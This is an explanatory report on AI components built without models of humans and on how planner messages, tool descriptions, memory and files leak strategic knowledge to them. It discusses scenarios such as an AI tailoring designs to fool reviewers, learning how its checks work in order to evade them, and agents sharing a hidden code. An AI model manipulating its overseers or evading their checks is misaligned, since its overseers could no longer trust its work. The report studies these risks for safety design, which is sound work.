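# How Tool Calls Pass Knowledge of People and Institutions to AI Components Built Without It

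## What is an AI component without human models, and why might messages undo the design?

In AI safety research, a human model is anything inside an AI system that lets it represent or predict what people think and want, or how they decide and react. Large language models learn good human models from their training text, which people wrote and which is often about other people. Some researchers have proposed building certain systems without human models. Such a system would be strong in chemistry, engineering or mathematics but know little about people, their institutions or its own situation. It might do valuable technical work while lacking much of what it would need to deceive or manipulate anyone.

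Many AI products now consist of several models and programs that send work to one another, and a restricted system of this sort would probably be one of those parts. Other parts that have ordinary knowledge of people would write its instructions and supply its documents. Its developers would have much less control over this material than over its training data.

### Early statements of the idea

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described an early version of this idea in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. A behaviourist genie would understand material objects and technology very well, but its designers would stop it from modelling minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. The name recalls the behaviourist psychologists, who declined to discuss what went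 on inside people's heads. The ban would cover human minds, other AIs and, according to the summary on Arbital, possibly the system's own mind.

Yudkowsky thought this was one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build and still leave it able to do something important. A commenter on the page doubted that anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness. Most of the other problems of controlling an advanced AI would remain. Yudkowsky's list of requirements includes reliably detecting every attempt by the AI to model a human, even when it is modelling something that humans have only partly affected. This is hard because most engineering problems that anyone will pay to solve involve such things.

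Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the general case for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They proposed no design but called for more practical work on AI without human models, because nearly every concrete safety proposal at the time relied on human judgement in its basic set-up.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about audits. Suppose an AI has designed a mass transit system for a new city, and its operators have tested the AI on invented city data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. If the AI knows about transit but has no model of people, reviewers' approval is fair evidence that the design is good. If it also knows what people find convincing, it may have fitted the design partly to the reviewers' taste, so their approval is no longer an independent check. Kumar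 and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose score becomes a weaker measure of understanding as it rises. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarises safety research, makes the same point in machine learning terms. Human approval can serve as a "test set" (examples held back from training to check the system) only if the system has not already optimised for it.

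Even when a system has no human model, engineers select for designs that fool them if they reject odd-looking designs and adjust the system until the designs look right. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker, because it acts between versions of the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval every time it works on a problem.

They also worry that bugs are more dangerous in an AI whose objective is tied to human preferences than in one with an abstract objective, like solving puzzles. For example, a sign error would make a system built to satisfy people do the reverse. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A good psychological model of people makes it easier to hide activity from them, anticipate their mistakes and find the loopholes they overlook. A system that accurately encodes what people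 value also gives hostile outsiders something to threaten.

Two further concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". A system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

### The difficulties they concede

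A system that knows nothing about what people want cannot help its users specify it. Someone has to turn a wish such as "better transport" into a well-specified problem that does not depend on people, and explicit specifications tend to leave out something the users care about. Kumar and Garrabrant add the important condition that humans must do this translation either alone or with systems that also do not model humans.

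Performance may also suffer. For some tasks, the best method could be to reproduce part of how humans think, which might bring in a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

The paper's concession about "implicit human models" is the one most relevant to messages. Even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people reveal a little about the motives behind them. A transit system is for passengers, so it is hard to specify one without modelling them to some degree. Abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers, and more so when the designer has tuned them to encode a practical human problem.

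Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their arguments decisive, but they concluded that a project should model people very well or not at all, and should choose early.

### STEM AI

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) outlined a system based on this idea, which Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics that do not require modelling humans. They would use transparency tools, which inspect what a neural network is computing, to make sure that the model was not reasoning about anything outside this "sandbox". A model without complex models of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people.

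Hubinger judged all eleven proposals on the same four criteria, and STEM AI's results are mixed.

A training objective is outer aligned if developers would like a model that actually pursued it. STEM AI's objective probably isn't. Hubinger expects that, in the limit, the best possible solver of technical problems would adopt goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources, and that put it at odds with humans. The system could still be safe overall if other measures kept that behaviour from developing in practice, and he thinks the absence of human models could make this significantly easier.

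Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. Hubinger finds the answer unclear, because a model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. In his view, developers could either try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or make sure that any such search is "myopic", meaning that it picks outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their consequences. He hopes either would be easier to enforce in a system that does not model people, because modelling an agent tends to make a system more agent-like.

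Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train AI this way without losing that lead. In 2020 Hubinger left open whether this was possible. It depended on how hard technical problems would be for machine learning compared with language or robotics, though there had already been progress in theorem proving and protein folding.

Hubinger names performance competitiveness, which asks whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do, as perhaps one of the biggest sticking points. A system that handles only technical problems leaves out many of those jobs. But protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous economic gains and help cure major illnesses, and STEM AI might be a perfectly good substitute for someone who wants those benefits. It cannot help align other AI systems, however, because its safety comes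 from not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. Hubinger therefore fears that STEM AI could produce powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be safe.

His outline covers how to train and monitor the system, but leaves open who would write the problems once the system was in use and what else those problems might contain.

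### Planners, tool calls and context

In current practice, another AI would often write the tasks for a restricted component, which is a model that its developers intend to be capable in a technical field while lacking human models. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for software teams, recommends that most teams start with a lead agent that plans the work, delegates parts of it to other agents and combines their results. The lead agent is a planner, meaning a general-purpose model that divides a task among other components. If a planner writes the restricted component's tasks, a system full of human models does the translation that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to reserve for humans or for systems without such models.

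The parts are usually sent as tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, with arguments, from one component to another program or model, which returns a result. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting language models to outside programs, gives a weather query as an example. The request consists of the tool's name and one argument, the location "New York". The reply is a line or two of text giving the temperature as 72°F and the conditions as partly cloudy.

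Few calls between two language models contain so little. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool has a name, an optional description and a schema that specifies which types of argument it accepts. One of those types is text, and a text argument can hold a paragraph as easily as a place name. Results and the error messages that help a model correct a failed request can also be free text.

There are practical reasons to give an AI component a detailed brief. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of its research system, which says that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Early versions of the system made errors such as launching fifty subagents for a simple query, and the engineers fixed these mainly by improving the prompts. An objective is a statement of what somebody wants, so a good brief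 contains some strategic information almost by definition.

Some systems pass on far more than a brief. *Multi Agent*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, distinguishes an ordinary tool call from a "handoff", in which the receiving agent can see the conversation history and add to it.

All of this enters the recipient's context, which is the text a model can read while working, as distinct from what it learned in training. In the arrangement Anthropic recommends, each subagent has its own context, so the planner's message makes up much of the information the subagent has at the start.

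### An antimicrobial coating

Suppose that a medical-supplies firm wants an antimicrobial coating for its catheters. Its planner can read the firm's email, sales records and regulatory files. It sends the chemistry to a restricted component for materials design, whose developers trained it on chemistry, physics and the behaviour of surfaces, and kept people and institutions out of the training data as far as they could. The planner's request might run like this:

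> Design a coating for silicone catheters that prevents bacterial growth for 30 days. Our previous coating peeled off after ten days in salt water. Silver release must stay below the limit the regulator accepted last time. The hospital group's purchasing committee rejected the previous product on price and decides again in March, so keep the unit cost low and add a one-page summary that will reassure the committee.

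The sentence about peeling contains technical knowledge, which is knowledge of how things in a scientific or engineering field work, apart from who wants them and why. It would be just as useful to a chemist who had never heard of the firm.

The committee's rejection and its March decision are examples of strategic knowledge, which is knowledge of people, institutions, goals or the system's own situation that would help the system plan around them or influence them. The system's own situation is included because an AI that knows how its operators check it can evade the checks more easily. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes, for much the same reason, keeping documents about a model's internal workings and about methods for detecting misaligned AI out of its training data. A planner could reveal the same kind of information just by mentioning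 that a second model will review the design.

The silver limit is both a constraint on the chemistry and information about what a particular institution was willing to accept. Deleting it would remove a constraint the component needs. A planner could send the number without mentioning the regulator, but some items that mix technical and institutional information are harder to separate.

### What a message can supply

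A component starts with what it learned in training, but the messages it receives can teach it more while it works. The safety arguments above concern what a system knows, regardless of how it learned it. If the component learns from its brief that the committee wants reassurance, the firm can no longer treat the committee's approval of the summary as an independent check on the coating.

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether developers could make an AI answer questions honestly by withholding the information it would need to predict what people would say. Some leakage seemed inevitable to him because human artefacts reveal how humans think, though he allowed that moderate amounts might be fine. His deeper objection was to any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from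 an increasingly sophisticated system. Keeping information about people from a component that takes instructions from a planner is harder than in the case he considered, because the component can learn more about people from each new task.

A message can give the component a fact, a skill or a reason to act. A fact, such as when the committee decides (in March), can be conveyed in one clause. Knowing how to win over a reluctant committee is a skill, which the planner might try to supply by attaching three summaries that earned approval, with notes on why each one worked. A reason to act gives the component a stake in the outcome. For example, the planner might remark that the firm will stop using the component if the committee says no again.

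The worries in the literature involve different mixtures of facts about people, skill in using them, and a reason to act. A few facts about the reviewers' taste can be enough to spoil an audit. Manipulation also takes skill, and a component with no grounding in human behaviour might hold every relevant fact about the committee and be unable to use them. Hubinger's fear of a system at odds with humans also requires a reason to act, since it depends on the system having goals that people stand in the way of. There is already some evidence on the use of supplied knowledge. O'Brien reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering a language model's training data cannot prevent it from using harmful knowledge that someone places in its context.

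No known experiment has put a restricted component behind a planner and measured how much strategic knowledge gets through. Most available measurements come from privacy research, where researchers count personal data such as names, diagnoses and account numbers. The Model Context Protocol's guidance similarly lists passwords, access keys, tokens and personally identifying information as sensitive parameters. The coating request contains none of these, so an auditor counting personal data would find nothing to report. Yet the request reveals why the committee refused the last product, when it will decide again and how the firm would like its members to feel. Privacy figures can therefore show how readily AI agents pass on more than a task requires, but they are at best a rough guide to how much of the extra information is strategic.

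## What can a single tool call tell the component that receives it?

The coating request reaches the restricted component inside a much larger bundle of text. Standing instructions and tool descriptions come before it, and documents, results and error messages follow as the work goes on. A program called a harness assembles the bundle, passes it to the model and runs the tools the model calls. Developers generally write harnesses for models that already have knowledge of people, so they have had little reason to keep references to people out of the text. The best public evidence about what the bundle contains comes from researchers' detailed examinations of coding agents' prompts and source code.

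### What arrives before the task

The system prompt, a block of standing instructions, comes first. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, measured its length in two popular coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code has a system prompt of about 4,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another 8,700 tokens describing 18 tools. OpenAI's Codex has a system prompt of 6,100 tokens and another 5,300 describing 21 tools. Many of these instructions are for the user's convenience, such as how to present data in a terminal and how to refer to a user whose pronouns are unknown. Even before seeing its task, a component that received them would know that a person reads its output.

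The coating firm could probably drop most of this. On 100 coding tasks, Park and colleagues found that a harness with no system prompt and little more than a command line did about as well as the commercial products. But they tested general-purpose models, which can guess much of what a system prompt would contain. A component without models of humans might depend more on written instructions.

Tool descriptions can reveal even more. Claude Code's command-line tool requires the model to describe each command in plain words, because "the user reads this description, often without seeing the command". One of the tool's parameters switches off the sandbox, the barrier that limits what commands can touch. A scheduling tool has a field for the model's reason, which, according to the tool's description, goes to telemetry, the developer's usage records. These details help an honest assistant communicate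 well. But if developers wanted a system to be ignorant of its own situation, the same details would partly reveal to it who checks its work and what the checker tends not to see.

Even a tool's name can be informative. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a documentation page for its agent-building software, the tool for passing customers to a "Refund Agent" is called `transfer_to_refund_agent` by default. If the coating component had a tool called `transfer_to_regulatory_agent`, it could learn that the firm deals with a regulator before reading the brief.

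Some harnesses also add material that the planner never wrote. According to Anthropic, most subagents in Claude Code start with the project's instruction files and a snapshot from Git, a program that tracks changes to files. The instruction files might name the customer and explain who approves designs. The snapshot might include the name of the current branch of work, such as `hospital-tender-march`. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes harnesses that insert the current time, the locale and the state of the computer, usually without the user seeing it. The coating component could use a date in late February to judge how close the committee's decision was, and the locale to guess which country's regulator matters.

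### The brief and what follows it

The task itself usually arrives as text, even when the call has a formal structure. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system in which a main agent delegates subtasks through a call with four fields. The main agent chooses the model that will do the work from a fixed list, and may specify a subset of tools. The other two fields, the task instruction and the context, are free text, and the schema describes the context as material "distilled from prior attempts". In the coating job, the old coating's failure in salt water and the committee's refusal would both belong in the context field, since each happened to a prior attempt.

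Arguments with fixed types reveal less, but still something. A requirement of 30 days suggests a device that stays in a patient for weeks. A maximum unit cost suggests a buyer who cares about price, especially if the same firm's other requests leave that field blank.

Retrieved papers add much more information about people and institutions. A chemist could use the methods section of a journal article on silver coatings without knowing anything about the authors, but the article also lists their names and employers, and often their funders and financial interests. The introduction gives the reasons the problem matters, which for catheters are infections and hospital costs. A dozen such papers would show which institutions pay for this research and which arguments researchers use to win their support. The planner's selection can also suggest what the firm is worried about, for example if the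 folder is full of one competitor's patents.

Much of this material may be unnecessary for the task. Park and colleagues measured how much of each tool's output their agents used, counting a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a number or file path. On average, the agents used only 27% of the tokens that tools returned, and they never used 36% of the outputs. These figures come from coding and document-search tasks, and they probably understate what was useful, because the measure misses any passage that changed an agent's approach without reappearing in its work. Still, they suggest that a typical result contains a lot of text that nobody chose for the recipient's benefit.

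A simulation may return only a column of numbers, while another AI model usually replies in prose. A toxicology model, for example, might report that the new design "should satisfy the reviewer who objected last year". Claude Code scans a subagent's final message before the parent agent reads it, but Anthropic built the scan to catch text that imitates system instructions. The scan marks or disarms those passages and leaves the rest unchanged, so the remark about the reviewer would reach the parent agent.

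Error messages give information about the setting of a task. When too many subagents are running, Claude Code returns "Concurrent subagent limit reached", which shows that someone has set a limit. If the coating component tried to open a pricing file, the reply might be that access is restricted and that requests should go to the compliance office. This reply would show that the file exists, that the component lacks permission to read it, and which department decides on access.

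A file path can contain both technical and strategic information. The path `/clients/northfield-hospitals/march-tender/peel-test-3.csv` leads to data the component needs, but it also names the customer and suggests that a competitive bid is due in March. Opening the file may give the component more information. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that several, including Mistral Vibe and OpenCode, add a folder's instruction file to the context when the agent reads something inside that folder.

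Shared memory carries information from one job to the next. Barbaste and colleagues found that the large AI companies' agents now differ most in who writes this memory and who reviews it. In Codex, a background process extracts memories from recent sessions and redacts secrets, then another agent organises the rest into files for future sessions. In Google's Gemini CLI, an extraction agent puts proposed memories in an inbox, and the user decides which to accept. Automatic redaction would probably leave in place a note that the purchasing committee dislikes technical jargon, because the note is not a secret in the way a password is.

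Memory can be almost entirely technical when the work is technical. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a pipeline in which AI agents turn a branch of mathematical physics into computer-checked proofs. Its orchestrator can give a subagent a style guide, a list of statements known to be false with counterexamples, or an earlier agent's memo about useful results in the proof library. None of these needs to mention a customer. Mathematics is an easy case, however, because its subject matter doesn't include people or institutions.

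### AgentLeak's seven channels

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for systems of several AI agents, provides a scheme for sorting this traffic. It distinguishes seven channels through which sensitive data can travel.

| Channel | What it carries | Example from the coating job |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Final outputs to users | The finished design and its summary |
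| C2 | Messages between agents | The planner's brief |
| C3 | Arguments sent to outside tools | A search for silver limits on catheters |
| C4 | Data that tools return | Papers and test results |
| C5 | Shared memory | Notes from the previous coating project |
| C6 | Logs and telemetry | A record of each brief and error |
| C7 | Files and stored records | The saved design document |

El Yagoubi and colleagues call C2 and C5 internal, because agents use them to coordinate, and the other five external, because they cross the system's boundary. Conventional security tools monitor the boundary. In one healthcare workflow the researchers audited, a scheduling agent sent the user a harmless appointment confirmation but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, so checking only the confirmation would have missed the leak. In the benchmark too, messages between agents leaked more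 often than final outputs did.

They define a leak using a list of protected fields, called a vault, and a smaller set of fields that the task requires. A leak occurs when the content of any channel resembles a protected field outside the required set closely enough to pass a threshold. For example, a scheduling agent is allowed to receive a patient's name and preferred times, but not the diagnosis. Developers of a restricted component could use the same method with strategic facts in the vault, such as the committee's objection and the month of its decision. However, the developers would have to list those facts in advance, and a yes-or-no test would not measure how much a vague hint had narrowed the possibilities.

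The scheme also needs adjusting for this purpose. A planner may reach the restricted component through a tool call, but that call belongs in C2, not C3, because it is a message between two AI agents. The scheme also has no separate channel for system prompts and tool descriptions, where Claude Code's remarks about what the user sees would appear. That omission is reasonable for a privacy audit, because these texts seldom contain a patient's records.

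### How agent software hands over work

How much information reaches a component depends heavily on how its harness transfers a task. Zhu and colleagues contrast ordinary tools, which have typed schemas, with subagents, which a planner briefs in natural language. They regard natural-language briefing as both the strength and the risk of delegation, because it is flexible but relies on the planner to write a good description, with no formal contract to catch a bad one.

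*Hermes* (2026), a study of models that reason by delegating parts of a problem, describes one of the sparser designs. Its subagents receive an assigned task, solve it and return a compact report. They never see the original problem or the delegating agent's history. In the coating job, this design would keep the firm's email and sales records from the component, though the planner could still write about the committee in the task.

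Claude Code's ordinary subagents also start without the parent's conversation. Anthropic tells developers that the prompt is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so it should include any file paths, error messages and decisions that the subagent needs. The tool's description includes an instruction for the planning model to "state the goal and what you have already ruled out". *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, includes a rule that every subagent prompt must be self-contained. This is sensible advice for getting work done, but a planner with only one chance to include everything its subagent might need has a reason to include too much.

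Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, notes that a subagent that starts fresh also receives its own system prompt and any skills (packaged instructions) that the developer has preloaded, in addition to the brief, the project files and the Git snapshot. It does not receive the parent's automatic memory. Soldani warns that "fresh is not the same as independent", because by default a reviewing subagent reads the same project instructions as the session it is checking.

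Other systems deliberately add the wider purpose. When SemaClaw starts a worker, its scheduler builds a prompt that includes the overall goal, the results of earlier tasks that the worker's task depends on, and the status of the other tasks in the group. Zhu and colleagues want each worker to have full context without having to ask the planner for it. In the coating job, a goal such as "win back the hospital group's contract" would reach the chemistry component even if the planner had described the task in purely chemical terms.

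Handoffs can reveal more because they share the conversation history. As documented in February 2026, OpenAI's software lets a developer install a filter to limit what the receiving agent sees. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls from the history. This could be the opposite of what a restricted component needs, because the filter may remove the test data and leave the conversation in which a customer explains what they want and why.

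Some designs pass on the user's original words unchanged. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework called JAZ in which every input to an agent, including its instructions and history, is a variable that the agent can hand to a subagent. When an agent's context fills up, JAZ prompts it to delegate the remaining work together with the original inputs, the full history, a summary and a list of next steps. In a simulated year of student life with 1,284 tasks in sequence, JAZ scored 73% on tasks that required recalling distant information, compared with 39% for a similar agent whose subagents lacked this access. The difference shows why engineers like to pass everything on. A firm that cuts the history to protect a restricted component may get worse performance, at least on long jobs where old details matter.

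Claude Code can also create a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. This is less of a concern for the coating firm, because a fork always runs on the same model as its parent. A fork of the planner therefore could not be a separately trained chemistry component.

Engineers sometimes withhold information on purpose. Under Claude Code's delegation instructions, a reviewer who is supposed to form an independent opinion should get the code from the planner but not the planner's conclusion. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar argument about audits, with a human reviewer instead of a model.

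### Measuring the leak in bits

Information theory offers a way to compare these messages. Let S be the secret, in this case the purpose behind the coating request, and let M be the message. A reader's uncertainty about S before the message arrives is its entropy:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of each possible purpose, and the sum runs over all of them. If the purposes are equally likely, the entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to identify the right one. Mutual information is the average amount by which the message reduces this uncertainty:

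I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen the message.

Suppose four questions determine the purpose of a coating order. Will the product be used inside or outside the body? Is the buyer a hospital group or a government agency? Is the firm trying to win back a lost customer or gain a new one? Is the buyer's main concern price or safety? The answers can combine in 16 ways, all equally likely, so the starting uncertainty about the purpose is 4 bits.

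The full brief contains the answers to all four questions. A stripped brief leaves out the buyer's objection but still mentions a hospital group and a previous product, so two purposes remain possible. A numeric specification gives only the material, the duration and the silver limit. These show that the product goes inside the body but leave the other three questions open, so eight purposes remain possible.

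| Message | Purposes left | Information leaked | Chance of guessing right first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 bits | 1 in 16 |
| Numeric specification | 8 | 1 bit | 1 in 8 |
| Stripped brief | 2 | 3 bits | 1 in 2 |
| Full brief | 1 | 4 bits | Certain |

These figures assume that each type of message narrows the list by the same amount whatever the true purpose is. Small choices by the planner can change them. If the planner adds a price limit to the specification only when the buyer cares about price, the receiving component can also infer whether the buyer cares about price, and the leak doubles to 2 bits.

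Mutual information is an average, which can hide occasional serious lapses. Min-entropy leakage, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), instead measures how much a message helps someone who gets a single guess:

L = log₂ (chance of a right guess with the message ÷ chance without it)

The chance with the message is an average over all the messages the reader might receive. For the three messages above, this measure equals mutual information. The stripped brief, for instance, raises the chance from 1/16 to 1/2, a factor of eight, or 3 bits.

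The two measures differ if the planner is unreliable. Suppose it states the exact purpose in one job out of four and reveals nothing in the rest. The mutual information, which measures the average leak, is a quarter of 4 bits, or 1 bit, the same as for the numeric specification. But the chance of a correct first guess is now 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/16), or about 30%, compared with 12.5% for the specification, so the min-entropy leakage is about 2.25 bits. A developer who worries about a component acting on one confident guess should therefore prefer the specification.

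Real briefs are much harder to score, because nobody can list every possible purpose or knows what probability the component assigns to each. A component with memory of earlier jobs for the same firm might start with far less than 4 bits of uncertainty. The numbers are most useful for comparing two versions of a message under the same assumptions.

### Limits that hold for any message

A developer can cap the information that tool calls leak without listing the secrets to protect. A connection's capacity is the most information it can carry, however the sender encodes it. A call that contains only one of 256 values can carry at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so 100 such calls can carry at most 800 bits. This cap applies to all secrets combined, including any the developer didn't anticipate.

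Eight hundred bits are still enough to disclose something damaging. They can encode 100 characters of plain text at eight bits each, and "The hospital group's purchasing committee rejected the previous product on price" takes only 80 characters. The planner and the component would need a shared code to communicate this way. In ordinary use, 100 values for coating thickness would reveal far less about the committee.

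The ceiling also holds only if the developer counts everything the component can observe. If the planner can choose among four distinguishable delays before each call, every call can carry another 2 bits, and the total rises to 1,000 bits. The planner's choice of tool and whether it leaves a field blank also count.

Free text can carry far more information. A field of 1,000 characters, each one of the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, could carry up to about 6,570 bits, as much as more than 800 single-value calls. English prose uses only a fraction of that capacity because it is so predictable, but that fraction is more than enough to describe a committee. The capacity of free text is the main reason some designers build interfaces that accept only a small set of values.

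Another general limit applies to editing. Suppose that an editor, which could be a program or another model, rewrites message M as a new message M′ before the component sees it. The data-processing inequality states that if the editor learns about the secret only from M, then

I(S; M′) ≤ I(S; M)

Rewriting cannot add information about the secret. If the editor starts from the numeric specification, which leaks 1 bit about the purpose, no paraphrase or expansion of it can leak more. This holds even if the editor has general knowledge of how hospitals buy equipment, as long as it has no other evidence about which of the 16 purposes is the true one.

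This condition is easy to break. A planner that edits its own messages has already read the firm's email, so it could explain who wants the coating when asked to make the specification clearer. An editor that has memory of the firm's earlier orders or can search its files has the same problem. A later stage can also have its own access to the secret. SemaClaw's scheduler, for example, adds the overall goal after the planner has written the task, so the worker would still receive the goal even if it were removed from the planner's text.

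The inequality also applies to one message at a time. A component that reads a specification, a file path and an error message can combine them, and together they may leak more than any one of them would suggest.

### Why the number of bits is a poor guide to danger

The answer to each of the four questions in the invented case carries exactly 1 bit, but some answers are more sensitive than others. A chemist needs to know whether the product goes inside the body, while knowing whether the committee cares more about price or safety is mainly useful for persuading the committee. A developer who sees only that a message leaks 1 bit cannot tell which of these facts it reveals.

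Likewise, a table of surface measurements might contain thousands of bits and reveal nothing about people, while a single bit could reveal whether anyone will check the component's work. *Measuring Information Leakage using Generalized Gain Functions* (Alvim et al., 2012) partly addresses this problem by letting the analyst decide how much each possible guess would be worth to an adversary, so that a leak about the committee can count for more than a leak about the catheter. But to set those values for strategic knowledge, the analyst has to judge in advance what a capable system might do with each fact.

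A further problem matters especially for a component without human models. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability to work out what a message implies. An encrypted file may contain a complete report in this sense, since unlimited computing power could recover it, but it is useless to someone who lacks the key. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. They begin with the set of prediction methods that a particular reader is able to use, called V. The usable information in M about S is then

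I_V(M → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | M)

The first term is the reader's average error when it predicts as well as it can without the message, and the second is its average error when it predicts as well as it can with the message. The error on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability the reader gave the correct answer. If V includes every possible method of prediction, the result is ordinary mutual information.

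Suppose the restricted component receives the full coating brief but has no concept of a purchasing committee or of rejecting a product on price. It still gives all 16 purposes the same probability, so its error stays at 4 bits. The usable information is zero, even though the mutual information is 4 bits.

Now suppose the planner adds a paragraph explaining that hospital committees compare bids when buying equipment, that a rejection on price means a cheaper product might have won, and that firms often try again with the same customer. This is general knowledge and adds nothing about this order, so the mutual information remains 4 bits. But if the component can now give the true purpose a probability of one half, its error falls to 1 bit and the usable information rises from zero to 3 bits.

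Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. An editor that knows nothing about the secret can still make a message more revealing to a limited reader by explaining it well. This is a problem for a pipeline whose planner is instructed to write clear, self-contained briefs. Developers also cannot measure the leak from the message alone. Testing the brief on a general-purpose model in place of the component would probably overstate what the component can use today, and it would not show how much more the component could use if the brief included one explanatory paragraph.

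## How much do AI agents pass on in ordinary use?

A planner with a free-text field could send the coating component everything about the hospital group's committee, or just a thickness and a temperature. The field's capacity sets only an upper limit, so experiments are needed to find out what planners actually write. Privacy researchers have run several. They usually give an AI agent an office task and a store of private facts, and count it as over-sharing when the agent sends a recipient more than its part of the task requires.

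Most of the results are percentages of runs or calls that revealed at least one unneeded fact, so a run that reveals one phone number counts the same as one that reveals a whole medical file. The recipients were ordinary models, tools and people, so the figures describe what senders tend to disclose. They are relevant here because a planner is also a sender when it briefs a restricted component.

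### Messages between agents

El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark, which sorts traffic into seven channels, comes closest to measuring what a planner passes on when it briefs another component. They prepared 1,000 scenarios, split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, of which the task required three. Two experts from the relevant profession rated each field, and it counted as required only if both thought the task probably or definitely needed it. In each run, a coordinating agent delegated work to one other agent. The researchers ran the scenarios on five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini) and collected 4,979 usable traces, or records of runs.

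Messages between agents contained unneeded private data in 68.8% of traces, compared with 27.2% for final outputs and 46.7% for shared memory. In 41.7% of traces, an internal channel leaked private data but the final output did not. When a single agent did the same tasks, its final outputs leaked more often, in 43.2% of traces. The two-agent version therefore leaked less in its final outputs, but it often leaked private data through a new channel that the user doesn't see. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that more structured prompts in the two-agent version may partly explain its cleaner outputs.

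Leakage varied widely by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of traces through messages and 3.3% through final outputs, while Mistral Large leaked in 96.2% and 47.5%. GPT-4o had the widest gap in percentage points, with 76.8% for messages and 17.2% for outputs. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's developers tuned its safety behaviour mainly for what users see. If so, a planner that leaks little to customers may leak much more to the components it directs.

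In 184 of the 226 leaks the researchers classified, the agent paraphrased the private fact, for example by giving a rough account balance instead of the exact figure. Simple pattern-matching cannot catch paraphrases, so the researchers used a small language model as a judge. On a separate set of labelled passages, the model wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones and missed 7.4% of the leaks. Paraphrase matters even more for strategic knowledge, such as a customer's motive, because it has no standard format that a filter could look for.

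In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents also put unneeded private data into the arguments they sent to outside tools. This happened in 62% of scenarios for GPT-4o-mini, rising to 86% for Llama. Logs exposed private data more often than arguments did, because models included private facts in their written reasoning even when they left them out of the call. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked private data through tool arguments in 74% of scenarios and through logs in 85%. A component that could read another agent's logs would therefore receive private facts that the agent had left out of its tool calls.

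The headline figure of 68.8% needs some care. In half of the 1,000 scenarios, someone tries to extract data, for instance by planting hostile instructions in a document. El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested four popular agent frameworks without attacks and found that messages between agents leaked data in only 28–35% of runs. They attribute the difference to the attacks included in the overall figure. But in their own breakdown, the leak rate was 69.3% without attacks, 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. Attacks made almost no difference to these leaks, so they cannot explain a gap of more than 30 points.

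Something else in the set-up must be responsible. The framework tests used a smaller sample of scenarios. Another attack-free test, on a set chosen for trying out privacy defences, gave a leak rate of 31% for internal channels with no defences switched on. The counting rule may also matter. The formal definition of a leak exempts the few fields that a task requires, but elsewhere the researchers treat all private fields as off limits for internal messages. Under that stricter rule, sending a scheduling agent only the patient's name would count as a leak. The results therefore suggest that somewhere between three and seven in ten ordinary runs over-share, but they don't show which end of that range is more typical.

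### Calls to outside tools

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) looked more closely at the arguments of individual calls. Li and Xu wrote 20 everyday requests containing personal information, each requiring one or two tools such as a weather service, a calendar or email. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each handled the requests twice, once with a standard prompt and once with explicit instructions, including examples, to minimise private data.

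| Model | Calls that over-shared, standard prompt | Calls that over-shared, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

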